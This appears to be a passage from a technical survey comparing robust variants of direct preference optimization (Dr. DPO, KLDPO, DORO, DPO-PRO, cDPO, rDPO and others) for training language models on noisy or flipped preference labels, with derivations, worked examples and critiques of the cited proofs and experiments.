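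Wu and colleagues also give a toy example with two pairs, one correctly labelled with h = −0.1 and one flipped with h = −1.0. At β′ = 0.1 the weights, scaled to average one, are about 2 and 0. They raise the weighted sum of h from −1.1 to −0.2, and Wu and colleagues say that they qualify as a worst-case distribution. But the weighted sum of the losses falls from 1.1 to 0.2, whereas an adversary would raise it to 2.0 by putting all the weight on the flipped pair.

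The proof of the loss formula mistakenly adds the divergence penalty in the Lagrangian instead of subtracting it. With the printed sign, setting the derivative to zero would give weights proportional to exp(ℓ_i/β′), the weights KLDPO uses. The next line of the proof has exp(−ℓ_i/β′), which matches equation 11 and the pseudocode in the appendix. Experiments that use this pseudocode therefore test best-case reweighting.

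The mislabelling has more serious consequences for Theorem 4.2. According to the theorem, the Dr. DPO loss plus an error term for finite data is an upper bound on the loss under an "ideal" distribution that ranks every pair correctly. In the proof, however, the quantity called a loss is the average of h, and an upper bound on log-likelihood is a lower bound on loss. For any weighting in a ball of radius ρ, what follows is

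Σ w_i ℓ_i ≥ L − β′ρ,

where L is the Dr. DPO loss. (The proof also omits the β′ρ.) A developer who drives L down learns nothing from this about how high the loss on correctly labelled data might be, whereas the worst-case loss R(θ) does limit it.

The theorem's error term has a separate fault. It is a multiple of b, an upper bound on h. Since h is the logarithm of a probability, it is never positive, so b = 0 is always a valid bound. The error term is then zero, no matter how small the sample is.

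Wu and colleagues come closest to discussing the direction in an appendix comparing DPO with DRO, where they write that the quantity DRO maximizes is "traditionally a loss, but varies in different applications". On that reading, "worst case" means whatever the inner maximization selects. They also state the practical effect clearly, annotating the weight in the gradient as reducing the impact of incorrect pairs and describing a small β′ as the conservative setting. Their description of what the method does is correct, although the name and the theorem are wrong.

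*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) also concludes that Dr. DPO is a soft minimum of the losses, not the worst-case risk.

### When the corruption happens

*Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses an argument about timing to defend best-case reweighting, which sounds like wishful thinking because it lets the learner choose the data it already fits.

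Suppose the training data are sound but conditions change after release. The developer has to choose the model before knowing the new conditions, so it makes sense to prepare for the worst case. This means choosing the model that minimizes the maximum loss over the possible distributions.

Now suppose that users are stable but something corrupted the data before training. Nature has already moved, and the developer sees the result. The clean distribution is somewhere near the observed one, so the developer can look for it. Blanchet and colleagues define a "rectification set" of distributions that the data might have come from before the corruption, and minimize over both the model and this set:

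min over θ of min over Q in the set of the expected loss under Q.

Annotators make their mistakes before training, which supports lowering the weight of badly fitted pairs, as Dr. DPO does. Xu and colleagues designed KLDPO for a mismatch that appears after training, when the eventual users' preferences differ from the annotators'. The two methods address different problems, so a developer who has both problems gets conflicting advice on how to weight the pairs.

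Optimism can produce a robust estimate. Take the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100. Their mean, 22, minimizes the sum of squared distances. Blanchet and colleagues cite a result in which the learner also chooses weights ω_i, subject to Σ 1/ω_i = n². For a guess θ, the best weights are proportional to 1/|x_i − θ|, and substituting them turns the weighted sum of squares into (Σ |x_i − θ|)²/n². The median, 3, minimizes this expression, so the outlier gets less weight without anyone having to identify it.

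Dr. DPO limits the influence of bad pairs in a similar way. Each pair contributes exp(−ℓ_i/β′), a number between 0 and 1, to the average inside the logarithm. Corrupting a share ε of the pairs can therefore change that average by at most ε, however large the losses become. If pair 5's margin fell from −2 to −10, the ordinary average loss on the five pairs would rise from 0.777 to 2.352, while the Dr. DPO loss at β′ = 1 would rise only from 0.579 to 0.622.

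#### How far the argument reaches

Blanchet and colleagues report a formal guarantee for estimating a mean. If the clean data have light tails and an adversary has corrupted a share ε of the distribution, the best-case estimator's error grows in proportion to ε√log(1/ε), which is the best possible rate. With plenty of data, the total-variation ball needs a radius of about 2ε, and it must contain only distributions whose mean barely changes when a small part of the distribution is removed. This restriction stops the learner from choosing an odd subset that happens to be easy to fit. Dr. DPO's ball has no similar restriction. Blanchet and colleagues leave optimality in wider settings to future research.

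Reweighting can remove a preference pair whose label was flipped, but it can't restore the correct label. The learner also has to recognize flipped pairs by their loss, which can be just as high on a clean but difficult comparison. The timing argument supports looking for the clean data, but it doesn't establish that the loss is a good way to find it.

A model that labels its own data is an extreme case. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) have a model answer each question many times and treat its most common answer as correct. They label responses that reach this answer as preferred over those that don't. Their variant of Dr. DPO reweights pairs only within each question and uses a lower temperature when the vote is close. On those questions, the lower temperature gives more weight to pairs that the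 model already fits, which makes the updates more cautious. Across six benchmarks and five models, the variant matched or beat the strongest competing method in 24 of 30 settings.

It protects against votes that another sample of answers might have reversed, but not when the model's most common answer is wrong. If a question has two possible answers and the model gets it right 40% of the time, a single answer is wrong 60% of the time, but the majority of 101 answers is wrong about 98% of the time, so more votes make the wrong label look more reliable. Wang and colleagues say that detecting such errors generally takes outside supervision.

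### Tilted losses

The Dr. DPO loss belongs to a family that Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, had already studied for ordinary prediction problems. They define the tilted loss

(1/t) log((1/n) Σ_i exp(t·ℓ_i)),

where t can have either sign. Setting t = 1/τ gives the KL worst case, and t = −1/β′ gives Dr. DPO. Li and colleagues recommend a positive t for fairness to badly served groups and a negative t for suppressing outliers, so they treat the sign as a choice that depends on what the large losses represent.

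The experiments with a negative tilt replaced some training labels with random ones. One task was to predict the biological activity of chemical compounds, and another was to classify small images. An ideal model, trained on only the uncorrupted examples, served as a comparison. All the tilted runs used t = −2, equivalent to β′ = 0.5.

| Share of labels corrupted | Compounds, error: ordinary | Tilted | Clean examples only | Images, accuracy: ordinary | Tilted | Clean examples only |
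|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.87 | 1.08 | 1.02 | 77.5% | 79.5% | 82.8% |
| 40% | 2.83 | 1.10 | 1.07 | 71.9% | 76.8% | 82.0% |
| 80% | 4.74 | 1.68 | 1.04 | 28.4% | 45.5% | 79.2% |

On the compounds, tilting nearly matches the ideal model even when 40% of the labels are random. The gains on images are smaller, and at 20% noise another noise-robust loss does better, with 80.5%.

Preference data probably resemble the images more than the compounds. A random number that replaces a compound's measured activity can be far from any plausible value, and squaring the error makes it stand out more. Reversing a preference label changes the loss only by the margin, which is small for many pairs. The results at 80% noise cannot carry over to preference labels. Li and colleagues explain that their method can recover the clean pattern from a minority of examples because the noise has no structure,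 but if 80% of binary labels are reversed, the reversed pattern is dominant. They also leave adversarial corruption to future work.

*Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (Aminian, Asadi and colleagues, 2024) later bounded the gap between the negatively tilted loss on the training data and the ordinary expected loss, even when individual losses have no upper limit. If the losses have finite variance, the bound shrinks as n^(−1/2). This rate requires a tilt that weakens as the amount of data grows, so it does not apply when a developer keeps β′ fixed. A fixed negative tilt keeps the tilted average below the ordinary one, which prevents the gap from closing.

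### Discarding the highest losses first

Zhai and colleagues designed DORO for datasets that contain both wrong labels and neglected groups. It assumes that a share ε of the training data are outliers, finds the easiest 1 − ε of the data, and takes the worst case within it. The objective minimizes over the model, then minimizes over which examples to discard, then maximizes over the weights of the rest.

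In each minibatch, DORO sorts the losses, drops the highest ones and applies a worst-case method to the rest. With ε = 0.2, it would drop pair 5 from the five example pairs. If the worst-case method then averages the highest-loss half of the remaining pairs, training uses only pairs 3 and 4. These two pairs also influence training most under Dr. DPO at β′ = 1, although it has no explicit worst-case step. DORO rounds down the number of examples to drop, so in a minibatch of 16 it drops nothing unless ε is at least 1/16.

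Zhai and colleagues compared the methods on recognizing blond hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. Accuracy on the worst-off of 16 groups was 53.9% with ordinary training, 66.4% with conditional value-at-risk and 72.2% when DORO first discarded the highest losses. On a dataset of toxic online comments, the figures were 64.6%, 63.9% and 68.0%, so conditional value-at-risk helped there only after the discarding step. With the chi-squared version on CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose only from 67.8% to 68.3%, well within the margin of error, and average accuracy fell from 83.9% to 82.2%. The paper's statement that DORO improves both average and worst-group accuracy on every dataset is therefore slightly too strong.

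In these experiments, the researchers picked the best model and settings using group labels in the validation data, which developers often lack. They found that choosing a model without such labels is very hard. On CelebA, the best share to discard was 0.5%, and discarding too much lowered accuracy.

Discarding high losses can also go wrong in principle. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) criticizes DORO's algorithm for having no convergence guarantee and shows that its filter can fail even at estimating a mean. For example, if 60 clean points are at 0, 40 outliers are at 100 and the current estimate is 60, the outliers are closer to the estimate than the clean points are. A filter that drops the 40 highest losses therefore drops only clean points. The mean of the remaining points is 67, so the next round again drops only clean points. Dr. DPO's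 weights depend on the current model in the same way, but its equal weights at the first step offer some protection if correct labels are the majority on each kind of comparison.

### DPO's β and low-quality responses

Wu and colleagues separately argue that DPO is already robust to low-quality responses, which they call pointwise noise. They also argue that β, the coefficient that keeps a DPO model close to its reference, should be smaller when the data are noisier.

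Their theoretical argument restates RLHF as a search for the policy with the highest expected reward within a KL radius η of the reference model. They call the resulting policy a worst-case distribution, but it is again the most favourable one in the ball. They then use the relation

β = √(V/(2η)),

where V is the variance of the reward across the reference model's responses. This says that a model may move further from its reference when β is smaller. Noise does not appear in the formula. It enters through the additional assumption that a worse reference model calls for a larger η, which is reasonable, since there is less to gain from staying close to a bad model. A noisier reference might also have a larger V, though, and that would raise β.

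The experiments support a narrower claim, that a smaller β helps DPO move away from a poor reference model. Wu and colleagues added low-quality responses only to the supervised fine-tuning that produces the reference model, and kept the preference pairs unchanged. On film reviews, with a reference model trained entirely on low-quality text, β = 0.01 worked better than β = 0.1. On Anthropic HH, a dataset of about 170,000 conversations with an assistant, the best β fell as the share of rejected responses in the fine-tuning data rose. But a smaller β does not make DPO insensitive to a poor reference model. At β = 0.1 on the film reviews, the model with the better reference earned clearly higher rewards until both had moved far from their starting points.

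In another experiment, Wu and colleagues damaged the preference data by masking random tokens in Anthropic HH. Standard DPO with β = 0.1 ranked 63.6% of test pairs correctly after training on the original data, 58.8% with 5% of tokens masked and 54.4% with 15% masked. They did not vary β in this experiment, so it is unclear whether a smaller value would have helped. They did try smaller values on film-review data with 40% of the labels flipped, and none brought DPO back to the performance it had with clean data.

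## Letting the adversary change only the label

KLDPO and Dr. DPO both respond to a doubtful label by reweighting the whole comparison, including its prompt and responses. Kim and colleagues object that the prompt and responses are rarely in doubt. Developers draw the prompts from a pool they chose and usually generate the responses with the reference model. More data reduces any remaining uncertainty about the prompts and responses, which developers who train in rounds keep replacing anyway. Labels are less reliable, and Kim and colleagues doubt that more data would remove the noise in them.

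They conclude that an adversary that can reweight whole comparisons is needlessly strong. It can put heavy weight on prompts users will rarely type, which slows learning on the prompts that matter.

This is a good argument against using worst-case reweighting to deal with label noise. But KLDPO's designers were worried about users who differ from the annotators, and more data from the same annotators doesn't fix that. The objection also doesn't apply to Dr. DPO, although Kim and colleagues include it among the methods they criticize. In their appendix, they write Dr. DPO's loss with exp(+ℓ/β′), which gives KLDPO's objective, whereas the actual Dr. DPO loss moves weight away from badly fitted pairs.

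### What moving a label costs

Suppose that a share p of annotators would prefer the first of two responses, and let m be the model's margin in favour of that response. The average loss is pℓ(m) + (1 − p)ℓ(−m). Since ℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + m, this equals

ℓ(m) + (1 − p)m.

For a fixed model, this loss is linear in p with slope −m. An adversary who may move p by at most Δ in either direction therefore moves it by the full Δ against the response the model prefers, which raises the loss by Δ|m|. The label-only worst case thus adds a penalty on confident margins, and the methods below differ mainly in how they set p and Δ.

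Without an adversary, the best margin m satisfies σ(m) = p. If p is above one half, the adversary lowers this target to p − Δ. If p − Δ is below one half, the best margin is zero, which in DPO leaves the reference model's relative preference between the two responses unchanged.

### DPO-PRO

In DPO-PRO, which NeurIPS also lists under the title *DPO-PRO*, each pair comes with a soft preference q, an estimate of the probability that the first response beats the second. The adversary may choose any p within a chi-squared distance ρ of q. With two possible labels, this distance is

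(p − q)²/q + (p − q)²/(1 − q) = (p − q)²/(q(1 − q)),

so the largest move is Δ = √(ρq(1 − q)). The worst-case preference is q − √(ρq(1 − q)) when the model prefers the first response and q + √(ρq(1 − q)) when it prefers the second. Values below 0 or above 1 are clipped to those limits. Since √(q(1 − q)) is the standard deviation of a single label, √ρ is the number of standard deviations that the adversary may move.

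The table gives the results at ρ = 0.1 when the model agrees with the majority. The target margins assume that the model can fit each pair separately.

| Soft preference q | Worst-case preference | Target margin without adversary | Target margin with DPO-PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.445 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.555 | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| 0.9 | 0.805 | 2.20 | 1.42 |
| 0.99 | 0.959 | 4.60 | 3.14 |

At this radius, the target margin is zero for any q between about 0.35 and 0.65, so a pair on which ten annotators split 6 to 4 does not push the model away from its reference.

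Kim and colleagues describe DPO-PRO as penalizing confidence where the preference signal is weak. The penalty per unit of margin is larger for divided votes, at 0.145 for q = 0.7 and 0.031 for q = 0.99. But the target margin falls by 1.45 at q = 0.99 and only 0.63 at q = 0.7, because at q = 0.99 the adversary raises the dissenting share from 1% to 4%. The model still ends up more confident on clear-cut pairs than on divided ones.

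When the model disagrees with the majority, the adversary strengthens the label. If q = 0.7 and the model's margin is −1, the worst-case preference is 0.845, and the push toward the majority's choice rises from 0.43 to 0.58. If ρ is below 1, clipping happens only in such disagreements. At ρ = 0.1, it happens only when the model prefers a response whose q is under 0.09.

#### Cost of computing it

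DPO-PRO adds almost no computation because the worst case for each pair has a closed form. Its adversary treats each pair separately, so the objective doesn't depend on the batch size, unlike the objectives in KLDPO and the method of Mandal and colleagues. The average gradient over a minibatch is therefore an unbiased estimate of the full gradient.

The proof of this has a small gap. It assumes that the worst-case preference is always unique, but at m = 0 every p gives the same loss. The penalty has a corner there, so its gradient does not exist. DPO training starts at m = 0, which is also the target for closely divided pairs. The printed formula gives one of the valid slopes at the corner, which is enough for ordinary training.

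Kim and colleagues note that a KL ball would also work, with a one-dimensional numerical search replacing the closed form. The same value of ρ would then allow a different change in q. For example, a KL radius of 0.1 lets the adversary lower q from 0.7 to about 0.485.

#### Where the soft preference comes from

Developers can estimate q by averaging the votes of several annotators or by asking a judge model repeatedly. They can also read it from the probabilities that a judge model assigns to its two answers, or convert a reward model's scores with the Bradley–Terry formula. In one experiment, Kim and colleagues trained a model to write rules for allocating health workers' phone calls to mothers in India, and asked a judge model to compare each pair of rules ten times.

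A small panel can make q look more certain than it is. If 70% of annotators would prefer a response, a panel of five is still unanimous 17% of the time. The estimate is then 0 or 1, so q(1 − q) = 0 and the adversary cannot shift the label's probability.

The same is true of an ordinary preference dataset, which has one hard label per pair, so DPO-PRO reduces exactly to DPO. For developers who still want robustness, Kim and colleagues suggest replacing the label 1 with 1 − ε. With ε = 0.05 and ρ = 0.1, the worst-case preference is 0.881 when the model agrees with the label, which has the same effect as smoothing the label further. Every pair then has the same uncertainty, so the method can no longer treat divided votes differently from clear ones.

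### Hard labels and total variation

Chi-squared divergence fails on hard labels because it divides by each label's starting probability. The reversed label starts at zero, so giving it any probability makes the divergence infinite. KL divergence has the same problem. Total variation only measures how much probability moves, so it lets the adversary give probability to a label that nobody recorded. Reweighting whole pairs, like using chi-squared or KL divergence, doesn't allow this.

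Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, use total variation in this way for rankings of any length. The adversary may move up to a probability ρ from the recorded ranking to any other, so the robust loss is

(1 − ρ) × (loss on the recorded ranking) + ρ × (largest loss on any ranking).

With two responses, the only other ranking is the reversed label. If m is positive, the reversed label has the larger loss, and the formula gives

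(1 − ρ)ℓ(m) + ρ(ℓ(m) + m) = ℓ(m) + ρm.

If m is negative, the recorded label already has the larger loss, so the adversary leaves it alone. Both cases together give

ℓ(m) + ρ·max(0, m).

For positive m, the slope is −σ(−m) + ρ. It reaches zero at m = log((1 − ρ)/ρ), which is 2.2 for ρ = 0.1. Beyond that point, training pushes the margin back down, whereas plain DPO keeps increasing it. At ρ = 0.5 or more, the target margin is zero.

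The table applies this loss to the five example pairs at ρ = 0.1. A positive push raises the margin.

| Pair | Margin m | Loss, DPO | Loss, label-only | Push, DPO | Push, label-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.049 | 0.349 | 0.047 | −0.053 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.313 | 0.413 | 0.269 | 0.169 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.598 | 0.618 | 0.450 | 0.350 |
| 4 | −0.2 | 0.798 | 0.798 | 0.550 | 0.550 |
| 5 | −2 | 2.127 | 2.127 | 0.881 | 0.881 |

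The label-only adversary raises the average loss from 0.777 to 0.861. A total-variation adversary with the same radius that reweights whole pairs raises it to 0.985 by moving weight from pair 1 to pair 5. The label-only adversary is milder here, as Kim and colleagues would expect, and it affects only pairs the model already fits.

Pair 5 keeps its full influence on the model. If its label is wrong, the label-only loss doesn't stop the model from learning it, and only limits how confident the model becomes afterwards. Dr. DPO reduces the influence of such a pair as soon as the model starts to rank the two responses in the opposite order to the label.

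### Longer rankings

For longer lists, Wu, Qian and colleagues use the Plackett–Luce model. An annotator picks each response as the best with probability proportional to e^score, then picks the best of the rest in the same way, and so on. With two responses, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

Wu, Qian and colleagues prove that the worst ranking lists the responses from the lowest score to the highest. It can therefore be found by sorting the K scores, which takes time proportional to K log K, instead of checking every possible order. Ten responses alone have more than 3.6 million orders. At each place in the ranking, the loss is the logarithm of the sum of e^score over the responses not yet placed, minus the score of the response placed there. The subtracted scores have the same total in every ranking, so only the sums determine which ranking is worst. If a higher-scoring response comes immediately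 before a lower-scoring one, swapping them keeps the higher score among the unplaced responses for one more step, which increases one of the sums and leaves the others unchanged. Each such swap raises the loss, and repeating them puts the responses in ascending order.

If three responses have scores of 2, 1 and 0, a recorded ranking that agrees with the scores has a loss of 0.72, and the reversed ranking has a loss of 3.72. At ρ = 0.1, the robust loss is 1.02.

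An annotator who confuses two similar responses is more likely to swap neighbours than to reverse the whole list. In this example, swapping the top two gives a loss of 1.53, far below the 3.72 from a full reversal. Using the same ρ for a long list therefore guards against a much worse error than such annotators make, which is a reason to use a smaller ρ for longer lists.

Treating each list separately also gives a better convergence guarantee. For fixed lists and log-linear policies, the robust loss is convex, and the number of samples needed to come within ε of its minimum grows as ε^(−2), against roughly ε^(−4) in the analysis by Mandal and colleagues. The bounds differ because their method needs large minibatches to approximate the worst case over the whole dataset, while here a minibatch of fixed size is enough. However, these are upper bounds for different objectives, and the older proof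 contains the error described earlier, so the comparison doesn't show that training is faster in practice.

### Separate radii for groups, prompts and labels

Fixing everything except the labels gives up protection against changes in who uses the model and what they ask. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, restore it by giving the adversary three separate budgets:

- The group radius limits how far the adversary can shift the proportions of different user groups, measured in total variation.
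- The prompt radius limits how far it can move prompts within a group, using a Wasserstein distance between their embeddings (the vectors that represent the text inside the model).
- The label radius limits how much probability it can move to the reversed label of any pair.

The responses stay fixed. Each group can have its own prompt and label radii, so a developer could allow for more label noise in one group than in another.

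Because the budgets are separate, the maximization splits into nested steps. For any prompt and pair of responses, the adversary first chooses the worst label distribution. Jian and Yang measure the change in this distribution with a Wasserstein distance that places the two labels 1 apart, which is the same as total variation. They get the same loss, ℓ(m) + ρ·max(0, m). The adversary then moves the prompts to maximize this loss, and finally shifts weight to the groups with the highest losses.

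Training follows the same structure:

1. For each pair in a minibatch, take several gradient steps that change the prompt's embedding to increase the loss. A quadratic penalty and a hard limit restrict the change.
2. Raise the weights of groups with high losses, then return the weights to the allowed set.
3. Update the model on the weighted loss.

This reduces to a version of Ramesh and colleagues' group-robust method when the prompt and label radii are zero, and to the two-response loss derived above when the group and prompt radii are zero.

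Moving embeddings makes the problem differentiable, but the adversary can reach points that no actual prompt produces. The bound on the error in the estimated parameters shrinks as n^(−1/4), the same rate as KLDPO's. But n is now the size of the smallest group, so dividing the data into many small groups weakens the guarantee.

The label and group radii can also interact badly. A larger label radius raises a group's loss even when the model fits the group as well as possible. A group's lowest possible average loss is 0.325 with a label radius of 0.1 and 0.056 with a radius of 0.01. If a developer gives the less reliable group the larger label radius, the group adversary is likely to shift weight toward the noisier data. Using the same label radius for all groups avoids this effect, but a group with many wrong labels can still gain weight because the model fits it badly.

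### When the model generates the pairs

Kim and colleagues see repeated sampling as a way to reduce noise in the prompts and responses. However, Li, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026) point out in *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* that when the current model generates the responses that annotators compare, it also influences which labelling errors appear in the data. Training can then amplify those errors. For example, if annotators favour wordy answers, the model learns to write them and the next round contains more of them.

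Their method builds on SAIL, an existing framework for training on comparisons between a model's own current responses. They call the source of the labels an oracle, which may be a group of annotators or a reward model. For every possible pair, the adversary may move the oracle's preference probability by up to ρ in either direction. The resulting objective is the SAIL loss plus

ρ·E|m|,

where E is the average over pairs that the current model generates. The penalty applies to both positive and negative margins because the oracle's preference is a probability strictly between 0 and 1, with room to move both ways. In the hard-label loss, the probability can only move down from 1, so only positive margins incur a penalty.

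Unlike DPO-PRO, this method gives the adversary the same freedom on pairs where preferences are divided as on clear-cut ones. The theory also requires the radius ρ to be smaller than the lowest preference probability on any pair. A radius of 0.1 is allowed only if no response would win more than 90% of the time, which rules out reward gaps of 2.2 or more.

The model can reduce the penalty by changing what it generates. Li, Gaur and Aggarwal give an example with two possible responses, which the reference model produces equally often. They write θ for the difference in log-probability between the two under the trained model. Ignoring the constant β, the average absolute margin is

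2|θ|σ(θ)σ(−θ).

The penalty rises to about 0.45 near θ = 1.5, then falls to 0.07 at θ = 5. By then the model almost always generates the same response twice, and a response compared with itself has a margin of zero. The researchers use the example to show that the penalty is not convex, so their convergence theorem guarantees only an approximately stationary point, where the objective is nearly flat. The example also shows a weakness of the penalty, which is zero for a model that always gives the same answer.

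The experiment used a small synthetic problem with 12 candidate responses per prompt and a policy with seven parameters. With a radius of 0.075, the penalty cut the average absolute difference in log-ratios from 0.49 to 0.0025, while the loss under the true preferences rose slightly, from 0.6923 to 0.6931. The robust model did better than the ordinary model under the worst-case preferences. But 0.6931 is log 2, the loss of a model whose margins are all zero, so the robust model was insensitive to labelling errors because it expressed almost no preference. The ordinary model had barely improved on log 2 either, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether the penalty preserves useful learning.

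## Assuming a flip rate and correcting the loss

A developer who is willing to assume how often labels are wrong can do without an adversary. Suppose that annotators choose according to the Bradley–Terry model and that uniform flips then reverse some of their choices at rate ε. Call the choice before any reversal the clean label. If its margin is m, the dataset contains a pair with margin m with probability 1 − ε and one with margin −m with probability ε. Since ℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + m, the expected DPO loss on the recorded labels is

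(1 − ε)ℓ(m) + ε(ℓ(m) + m) = ℓ(m) + εm.

Random flips therefore add εm to the clean-label loss, and this term penalizes confidence in the right answer. Of the two standard corrections, one increases this penalty and the other reduces it.

### cDPO and rDPO

Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, proposed conservative DPO (cDPO) in a 2023 note. It treats each recorded label as right with probability 1 − ε and wrong with probability ε, and averages the two losses. Writing m for the margin of the recorded label, the result is

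(1 − ε)ℓ(m) + εℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + εm.

Classifiers have long been trained with the same method, called label smoothing. But the flipped labels already add a penalty of this form, and cDPO adds another. In terms of the clean margin m, cDPO's expected loss is ℓ(m) + 2ε(1 − ε)m, so for small ε the penalty is nearly twice what the flips alone add.

Chowdhury and colleagues subtract the reversed loss instead. Their robust DPO (rDPO) uses

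[(1 − ε)ℓ(m) − εℓ(−m)]/(1 − 2ε) = ℓ(m) − cm, where c = ε/(1 − 2ε).

To check that this is an unbiased estimate of the loss on clean labels, take the expectation over the flip:

(1 − ε)(ℓ(m) − cm) + ε(ℓ(m) + m + cm) = ℓ(m) + εm − (1 − 2ε)cm = ℓ(m).

The last step holds because (1 − 2ε)c = ε.

A third option is to maximize the exact likelihood of the recorded labels, which means minimizing

−log((1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m)).

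cDPO's loss is an upper bound on this one, by Jensen's inequality. Chowdhury and colleagues reject both because their expected values differ from the clean DPO loss. For the exact likelihood this objection is weak. With enough data its minimum is at the same margin as the clean loss, so only the value of the loss is biased, and training doesn't depend on that. Its real drawback is that it isn't convex in m.

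The table shows how strongly each loss pushes up the margins of the five example pairs at ε = 0.1.

| Pair | Margin m | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Exact likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.047 | −0.053 | 0.172 | 0.042 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.269 | 0.169 | 0.394 | 0.230 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.450 | 0.350 | 0.575 | 0.367 |
| 4 | −0.2 | 0.550 | 0.450 | 0.675 | 0.430 |
| 5 | −2 | 0.881 | 0.781 | 1.006 | 0.430 |

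cDPO lowers every push by 0.1 and rDPO raises every push by 0.125. If pair 5 has a wrong label, rDPO learns it faster than plain DPO does. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge this, and reply that correct labels outnumber wrong ones, so the extra push helps on average. rDPO makes no attempt to find the wrong labels. The exact likelihood is the only one of these losses that halves the push on pair 5.

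### The margins each loss aims for

Suppose 90% of clean labels favour the first of two responses and the flip rate ε is 0.1. The share of recorded labels favouring it is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. With unlimited data and a fully flexible model, DPO settles at a margin of 1.52, cDPO at 1.13 and rDPO at 2.20, which is the true reward gap.

All three rank the two responses in any pair correctly as long as ε is below one half, but flips distort the size of the margin. For near-ties, DPO's margin is about 1 − 2ε times the true gap, which has the same effect as training on clean labels with β divided by 1 − 2ε. A developer who tunes β on noisy data has therefore already made part of rDPO's correction. The distortion is larger for clear-cut pairs because the recorded share cannot exceed 1 − ε. At ε = 0.1, this limits DPO's margin to 2.2, however large the true gap.

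These targets describe training that has converged. Im and Li argue in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* that analyzing a limited number of training steps better matches how developers train language models.

### cDPO is nearly a worst-case method

The label-only loss of Wu, Qian and colleagues, with total variation and two responses, was ℓ(m) + ρ·max(0, m). When the model agrees with the label, m is positive and this loss equals the cDPO loss with ε = ρ. So on every pair that the model ranks as the annotator did, a developer who smooths labels at 10% is already training against an adversary who can move 10% of the label's probability.

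The two losses differ when the model's ranking contradicts the label, because cDPO still allows for a flip there and the adversary does not. On pair 5, the push is 0.781 under cDPO and 0.881 under the adversary. cDPO therefore pushes slightly less on badly fitted pairs, though still much more than Dr. DPO does.

The cDPO and worst-case losses have the same minimum for a single label, but their minima can differ when labels on the same comparison conflict. cDPO then shrinks a narrow majority's preference, and the worst-case loss can remove it entirely. If 55% of the recorded labels favour the first response and ε = 0.1, the target is 0.20 under plain DPO, 0.16 under cDPO and zero under the worst-case loss.

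### How much data rDPO needs

Chowdhury and colleagues bound the suboptimality gap, which is the difference in expected reward between the best policy and the one that rDPO learns. For log-linear policies it is at most of the order of

√κ/(γβ(1 − 2ε)) · √(d/n),

where d is the number of policy parameters and n the number of pairs. The constant κ is small when the starting model's responses cover the features that other policies would use. The constant γ is a lower bound on the slope of the logistic function, and it shrinks exponentially as the largest possible margin grows.

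Setting ε = 0 gives a bound for DPO on clean labels. Flips therefore multiply the error bound by 1/(1 − 2ε), and the number of pairs needed for the same bound by the square of that:

| Flip rate ε | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs needed, relative to clean labels | 1.6 | 2.8 | 6.3 | 25 | 100 |

For near-ties, any method would find this drawback hard to avoid. Flips shrink the recorded share's distance from one half by a factor of 1 − 2ε, while the random variation in a sample of votes stays the same size.

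The dependence on d may be worse than it appears, because κ can itself grow in proportion to d. The proof also assumes that the sampled pairs cover every feature direction. Without this assumption, the bound gains a term that falls only as n^(−1/4). Chowdhury and colleagues extend their bound on the parameter error to neural networks, but the extended bound contains a term that more data does not remove.

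### Variance and runaway margins

Unbiasedness says nothing about how much the loss varies from one draw of flips to the next. For plain DPO, a flip changes the loss by m, so the variance is ε(1 − ε)m². For rDPO it is

ε(1 − ε)m²/(1 − 2ε)².

The standard deviation is 0.375|m| at ε = 0.1 and 2.4|m| at ε = 0.4. Chowdhury and colleagues describe the variance as bounded, but they calculate it after multiplying the loss by 1 − 2ε. This stops the variance from growing as ε approaches one half only because it shrinks the useful signal by the same factor.

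rDPO's loss also has no lower bound. As m grows, ℓ(m) goes to zero and −cm keeps falling, so a model can always reduce its loss by becoming more confident. Pair 1 already has a loss of −0.326 at ε = 0.1. Plain DPO has no finite optimum on a single label either, but its push fades as the margin grows. rDPO's push never falls below c, which is 0.125 at ε = 0.1 and 2 at ε = 0.4. At the higher rate the five pairs receive pushes between 2.05 and 2.88, so the model gets nearly the same instruction from a pair it has learned as from one it hasn't.

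Conflicting labels on similar comparisons can limit how large the margins grow, but ordinary datasets have one label per pair, and a large model can fit many of those labels separately. The theory avoids this problem by capping the size of the parameters. In practice, developers have to rely on stopping training early.

The problem comes from the logistic loss. Chowdhury and colleagues note that their correction also works for IPO, which uses the squared loss (m − ½)². The corrected loss is (m − ½)² − 2cm, which has its minimum at m = 1/(2(1 − 2ε)). At ε = 0.1, the correction raises the target from 0.5 to only 0.625.

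### Where the rate comes from

Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their theory that the developer knows ε, but in practice they tune it. On Anthropic HH, where nobody knows the true rate, they tried 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and 0.1 gave the best accuracy on held-out comparisons. They then trained models on the same data with DPO and with cDPO, using the same ε for cDPO. Judge models compared each trained model's answers with the dataset's chosen responses, and the table gives the percentage improvement in win rate over the starting model.

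| Model | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 22.2 | 18.3 | 24.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 45.8 | 39.2 | 51.2 |

The harder a loss pushes, the higher it ranks. One would expect this if rDPO were correcting for flips, but also if all three models had trained too little or with too large a β. The comparison also favours rDPO somewhat, because the researchers chose ε for rDPO and gave cDPO the same value.

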